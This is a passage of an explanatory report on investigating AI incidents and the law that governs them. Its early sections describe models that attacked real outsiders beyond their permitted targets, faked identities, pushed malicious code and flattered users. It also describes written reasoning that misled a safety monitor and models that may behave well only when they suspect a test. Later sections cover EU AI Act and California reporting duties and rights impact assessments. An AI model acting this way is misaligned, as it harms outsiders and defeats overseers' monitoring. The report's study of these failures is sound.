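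An AI model's written reasoning can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included the written reasoning, and about 50% when it was removed. It is probably better for investigators to read the actions before the explanations.

### Replaying the incidents

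To replay an incident, researchers cut off the record at a chosen point, edit it and have the model continue from there. Another model simulates the replies of outside systems, so the replay doesn't affect real ones. Because a model's responses can vary between runs, the researchers run each version repeatedly and compare how often the attack continues in each.

The table shows some of Anthropic's results. For Opus 4.7, the rates include harmless-looking steps such as reading the target's public pages.

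| Model | What the researchers added | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before its next step | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
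| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The first row is the most troubling. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead just as often. It abandoned its original route only when told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

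Opus 4.7's behaviour needed a different explanation. It had recognised from the start that the company was real, so more proof of that made no difference. The important question was whether it had permission. In its reasoning, it had treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and the website was reachable from the test network.

A replay can also show that good conduct was partly luck. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which looks reassuring in the log. But when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten steps carried the same independent chance, the probability of a stop within n such stretches would be

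1 − 0.945ⁿ

which reaches one half after about 12 stretches, or 120 steps. If the chances were not independent, the model might have gone on indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is right. When the instructions offered a penalty-free way to end a broken task, the model took it every time within four steps of losing its target. A missing exit was therefore probably part of the cause.

Anthropic doesn't say how many replays most of these percentages are based on, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. AISI reports running 225 replays per model, each up to 50 turns long, starting when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and AISI edited that summary to add clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. It ran 25 replays for each even number of clarifications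 from 0 to 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, even though about four were usually enough for it to say, when asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they said it would do harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

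AISI then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The other 22 replays matter more for explaining the behaviour, because the prohibition stopped most of the attacks after sixteen clarifications about the victim had stopped none.

The two sets of replays seem to conflict on whether Mythos 5 would stop once told plainly that its target was real. The position of the message may explain this. Anthropic put its blunt statement in the last thing the model read, while AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary. The reminders in the table also lost much of their effect within three steps. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

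Replays have two weaknesses that more runs can't fix. The model starts with a record full of its own earlier misconduct and may continue the pattern. It may also notice that the replies are invented, which is why AISI left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of its main replay results.

### Training, test design and newer models

AISI's researchers could not examine how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. They suspect that training favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they describe their evidence as indirect.

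Anthropic found no single root cause, even though it had the training records. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0% late in training, so the training probably did not reward it directly. Anthropic did identify a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward accepting that a task can't be done, and it released the other. Employees found the released version more usable, but it had done slightly worse in alignment tests.

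The two versions also differed in other ways, so Anthropic ran a more controlled experiment. It continued training a partly trained copy of the model with more of these exercises, then scored biased reasoning in 60 simulated runs on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The new copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The exercises evidently help in simulations, but it is unknown whether they would have prevented the real incident.

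The tests also contributed to the incidents. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up its exercise incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which it said pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been cut off from the internet. The causes overlapped, as in the Dutch childcare scandal, so nobody can divide the harm between them.

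AISI and Anthropic each built simulated exercises to find out whether the problem went beyond one model, and got very different results. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke the models. Neither set of figures measures how often this would happen in ordinary use.

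XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the newer Claude models did better in both sets of results, but that the two organisations disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or from the newer models recognising more often that they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer models did so far more often. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed would score as well as one that always behaves well, so AISI is right not to credit the training yet.

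### What happened to the outsiders

Both investigations cover the models in much more detail than the people the models attacked. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI said in August that its inquiries "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". By October it was more definite, stating in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) that no real-world harm was caused. The project had not accepted the malicious code. Anthropic says the same runs "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true if the impact was a developer's wasted time and some unpleasant pressure from invented people. Under the OECD's definitions this looks like a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would probably count it as a near harm.

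Anthropic's own incidents affected outsiders. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted an account. Anthropic rates that case as less worrying than the Mythos 5 case, even though the 15 systems that installed the package in the Mythos 5 case probably all belonged to security companies that examine suspicious software in isolation. Anthropic's ratings measure how badly the model behaved, and they are reasonable for that purpose, but someone rating the harm to victims might well reverse the order. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but its assessment doesn't estimate how much the break-ins harmed them.

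### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Sometimes investigators need to explain the decision to release a model more than the model's behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after completing the release and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

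The update had done well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI attributed the flattery to several changes that had each looked helpful but combined badly. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought these ratings had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The early trial with users had a similar flaw, because a flattering model is likely to do well when success is measured by whether people like it.

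OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics were good. Its account is open about the decision but gives less detail about the cause. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with each change removed in turn, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed. It also did not estimate how many users had acted on bad advice.

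### Who gets to investigate

A strong argument for letting developers investigate themselves is that they know so much about their own systems. Only Anthropic could retrain a copy of Mythos 5 or search hundreds of millions of its records. Developers can also start at once, without negotiating access. But speed led to mistakes here, since the July account missed one incident and misinterpreted the others. Anthropic also had to correct two details of the September assessment, including how many systems the research model had entered.

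The main objection to developers investigating their own models is that they have a product to sell and choose which experiments to run and which results to publish. This can lead to an incomplete account, like the one Cruise gave of its 2023 crash. Anthropic did publish things that embarrassed it, including the training decision and the full Mythos 5 transcript, which outsiders can check, though they can't check anything it left out. AISI had no product to defend, but it was investigating a failure in its own test.

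METR is therefore reviewing both cases. Its September agreement with Anthropic ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. It covered records from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information.

Both companies have since made broader arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information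 and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is hard to avoid, because session records can contain victims' data or directions for repeating an attack. But a company could also use redaction to hide an awkward finding, so evaluators should at least mark each cut and say what kind of material is missing. The agreed scope of the assessment may matter even more, because an assessor with no access to training records could, like AISI, show what a model did but only guess where it learned to do it.

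Outside scrutiny is also spreading beyond these two companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. As with New York's hiring audits, the companies under review will hire their own auditors. They must do so a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

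## What assessments and incident reports does the law require?

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI developers rests on contracts and voluntary promises. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this scrutiny compulsory. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to a regulator, and some deployers must assess the danger to people's rights before they use such a system. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those that keep products such as lifts safe. Most of these duties have little practical effect until December 2027, but developers of the most powerful models already have to report serious incidents.

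### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The serious incidents that must be reported under Article 73 do not include near misses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how regulators might interpret the categories that are included. Serious harm to health would include any condition that puts someone in hospital, and a psychological illness that stops them from functioning day to day. Property damage would count only if it made the property unusable for its purpose and exceeded 5% of the purchase price.

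A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened in the same form without it. This is the counterfactual test again, and it includes indirect causes. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient gets the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment tool discards well-qualified candidates because of their sex or ethnicity, and the employer sees only the remaining candidates.

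The scan example is a little misleading because Article 73, which sets out the Act's reporting duty, limits reports about medical devices to breaches of rights. A misdiagnosis that injures a patient would normally be reported to the medical device regulator instead.

The draft sets a much higher threshold for reporting breaches of rights. A breach is reportable only if it interferes significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", because regulators would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expects broad reporting duties, partly because the draft also mentions a single person refused a loan after a faulty credit score. But that example illustrates indirect causation, and one refused loan would probably not meet the "large scale" requirement.

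Angela Lipps's arrest probably wouldn't have to be reported either. The draft's example of a reportable problem with face recognition is a system that frequently misidentifies people from certain ethnic groups, whereas in her case the technology contributed to a single wrongful arrest. The draft also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, and the detectives in Fargo may have misunderstood a correct match. Her five months in jail could therefore go unreported, even though the ruin of a €30,000 machine might have to be reported within 15 days.

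### Deadlines and investigations

The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a house fire low priority, and a resident dies before the fire engine arrives. The fire service notices the error on 3 March and tells the software's provider the same day. If the resident would probably have survived with a prompt response, the provider has until 13 March to report the death to the regulator in the country where it happened. It can send an incomplete report first. If the regulator receives the report on 13 March, it has until 20 March to take appropriate measures,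 which may include a recall.

Under the draft, the fire service, as the deployer, has 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the fire service takes over the provider's duties.

The provider also investigates its own system, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. If the provider retrained the call-ranking model the day after the fire, for example, nobody could replay the call on the version that failed.

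The reporting deadline runs from when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never compares results between groups may never find a discriminatory pattern to report. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator would have to discover the unreported incident before it could impose that fine.

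### When the duty starts

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, with placeholders for some examples, and took comments until November. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice about the Commission's plans, the final version was due during 2026. It does not seem to have appeared by early December.

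The law most likely requires no reports under Article 73 before December 2027, although the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include the ones that define those systems.

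Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it unless its design later changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling the same model to new customers. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The makers of some of the oldest tools, designed before bias testing was required, could therefore be the last to file incident reports.

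Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority.

### One break-in under two laws

In July 2025 only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California adopted one that September. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

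- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The resident's death in the fire example would fall far below that threshold, and a misranked call is not a loss of control.

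A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, shows how differently the two laws work. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

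In the EU, this case falls under a separate article of the AI Act, Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed a code of practice that details this duty and calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

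The incident probably was not reportable in California. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion as far as is publicly known. Only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and for that the agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself, not just attack an outsider. SB 53's reporting rules therefore cover disasters and some of their warning signs, but they leave out many failures that might help prevent disasters if studied.

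Companies sometimes report more than they have to. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event does not obviously meet the Act's definition, since nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. But under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just said it needed to disclose more. Hennis also points out that the code, unlike the Act, tells developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks.

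According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The reports it already had were evidently not enough to establish the number of incidents.

Experience in other industries suggests that one reporting system can't easily both hold people accountable and help others learn from failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* reviewed nine industries and found that few systems try to do both, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. US aviation runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, from pilots to airport workers. One study estimated that aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. AI failures such as biased credit scores may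 be reported less often, because they are harder to notice than bird strikes and more embarrassing to admit.

### Assessments before use

Since 2018 the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. The organisation doesn't have to publish the assessment, but if the risk remains high despite those measures, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

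Article 27 of the AI Act will also require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment from December 2027. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool, even though the Act classes the tool as high-risk.

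The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) overlap but cover different questions. A welfare agency that wants software to pick claims for investigation would use the DPIA to examine whether it needs each claimant's address history, and the FRIA to examine which claimants the software will wrongly send to an investigator and how that will affect them. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the DPIA in the FRIA. Deployers may welcome this because the paperwork can be long. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the two, runs to 64 pages.

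In November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for Article 27 and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the regulator, according to Uuk.

### Scoring a system that has already failed

Some governments give officials a scale for rating how bad the consequences of a risk would be. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* has five levels for each kind of risk. Officials have to judge likelihood separately. The levels for unfair discrimination are roughly as follows.

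| Level | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Insignificant | Negligible, and fixed before it causes harm |
| Minor | Isolated cases that affect a few people |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups |
| Major | Major, tangible harm to individuals and several groups; regaining trust takes substantial reform |
| Severe | Systemic harm across much of the population; public outrage and perhaps legal action |

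The failure at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, is a good test because it is well documented. An official who knew about the disparity in DUO's checks and the roughly 10,000 students it penalised would probably choose "major".

An official rating the system in 2012 could easily have chosen "minor". The software didn't use origin, each check was a short visit, and most recipients would never get one. The official might also have assumed that staff would correct any bias in the software, not add to it.

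Another problem with the wording is that several levels depend on how the public reacts. By that measure, DUO's system would have been rated harmless for the 11 years before journalists exposed it. "Public outrage" measures harm to the government, so a table for rating harm to people would be better without it. The Australian table already has a separate row for harm to the government.

### Can a rights violation be graded?

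Scales like this rate harm to a right by degree, but many lawyers think a right is either violated or not. In their view, a police search of a home without legal grounds is not "minor" because the officers were quick and polite.

*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes a dispute over whether violations of rights can be assessed as risks. On the traditional view, an organisation either respects a right or violates it. On the risk-based view, an assessor predicts what may go wrong and rates how likely and how severe it would be. Critics of the risk-based view say that combining the two could change what a right means in unpredictable ways. A company might conclude that a violation such as discrimination is acceptable because it is rare and mild, reasoning that is normally applied to problems like late deliveries.

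Those who favour grading reply that the law already requires it. They argue that a regulator with 50 cases and five investigators has to decide which violation is worst, and that a deployer can't weigh safeguards against a danger without measuring it. Malgieri and Santos take a middle position. They start from rights rather than damage, because a person's rights can be interfered with even when there is no loss that a court could price. But they treat interferences as a spectrum, from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and want assessors to measure them with concrete criteria for individuals, groups and society. They object that existing methods define severity circularly, with words such as "gravity" and "intensity".

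Courts often decide whether a right has been violated by asking how far an interference goes and whether the reason for it is good enough, which weakens the yes-or-no view. DUO's checks, for example, were unlawful partly because age and type of education predicted so little misuse. But defenders of the yes-or-no view are right that a low score can't make an unlawful practice lawful, so an assessor should first settle whether the system is legal and use the grades only to decide what to fix and how urgently.

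Newer European methods grade each right separately. One method, for EU-funded researchers, rates likelihood and severity on four levels each, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights (Rijo, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026). Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free tool that also uses four levels for each right (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026). The ban on averaging is sensible because an average can hide a serious problem. If a system has a level 4 effect on one right and a level 1 effect on nine others, the average is 1.3.

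### Does an assessment predict failure?

Amsterdam's Smart Check project aimed to use software to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, a job caseworkers did by hand. The city did almost everything that guidelines on responsible AI recommend. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, had outsiders review it, and consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. A first bias test showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the gap between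 Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the model was biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also did not show that the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city dropped the model after spending roughly €500,000.

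The bias test probably failed to predict this for two reasons. The past investigations covered people whom caseworkers already suspected, who may have differed from ordinary applicants. Small groups also make a test imprecise. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 of 100 honest applicants in each of two groups. The measured rates are equal, but chance could hide a true gap of about 13 percentage points in either direction.

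The pilot did what the earlier assessments could not, before the city adopted the model. This is good evidence for testing a system on real cases while people still make the decisions. It is weaker evidence against paper assessments, since they led the city to look for bias.

Some completed assessments miss the main problem. South Wales Police carried out a data protection impact assessment before scanning crowds with live facial recognition, but assumed in it that the scans did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that they did, and that the assessment was therefore deficient. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

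Two cases are too few to show how well assessments work in general. Someone would have to compare many ratings with what happened later, as in this invented example of 200 systems.

| Rating before use | Systems | Later failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Low risk | 160 | 8 | 5% |

These ratings would be useful, because the high-risk systems failed four times as often. But half of the failures would still come from systems the assessors had rated low risk.

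An assessment can also look wrong because it helped prevent failures. If the high ratings had led deployers to fix their systems and prevent six of the eight failures, only 5% of the high-risk group would have failed, the same as in the low-risk group. A researcher who saw only the results would conclude that the ratings were worthless. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would need to know what each deployer changed after its assessment.

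Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for legally required assessments. Organisations can keep their data protection assessments private, and many systems have no assessment at all. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used. From December 2027, European regulators should receive both rights assessments and incident reports, sometimes about the same system. If they match the two, they could fill in the table with real numbers.
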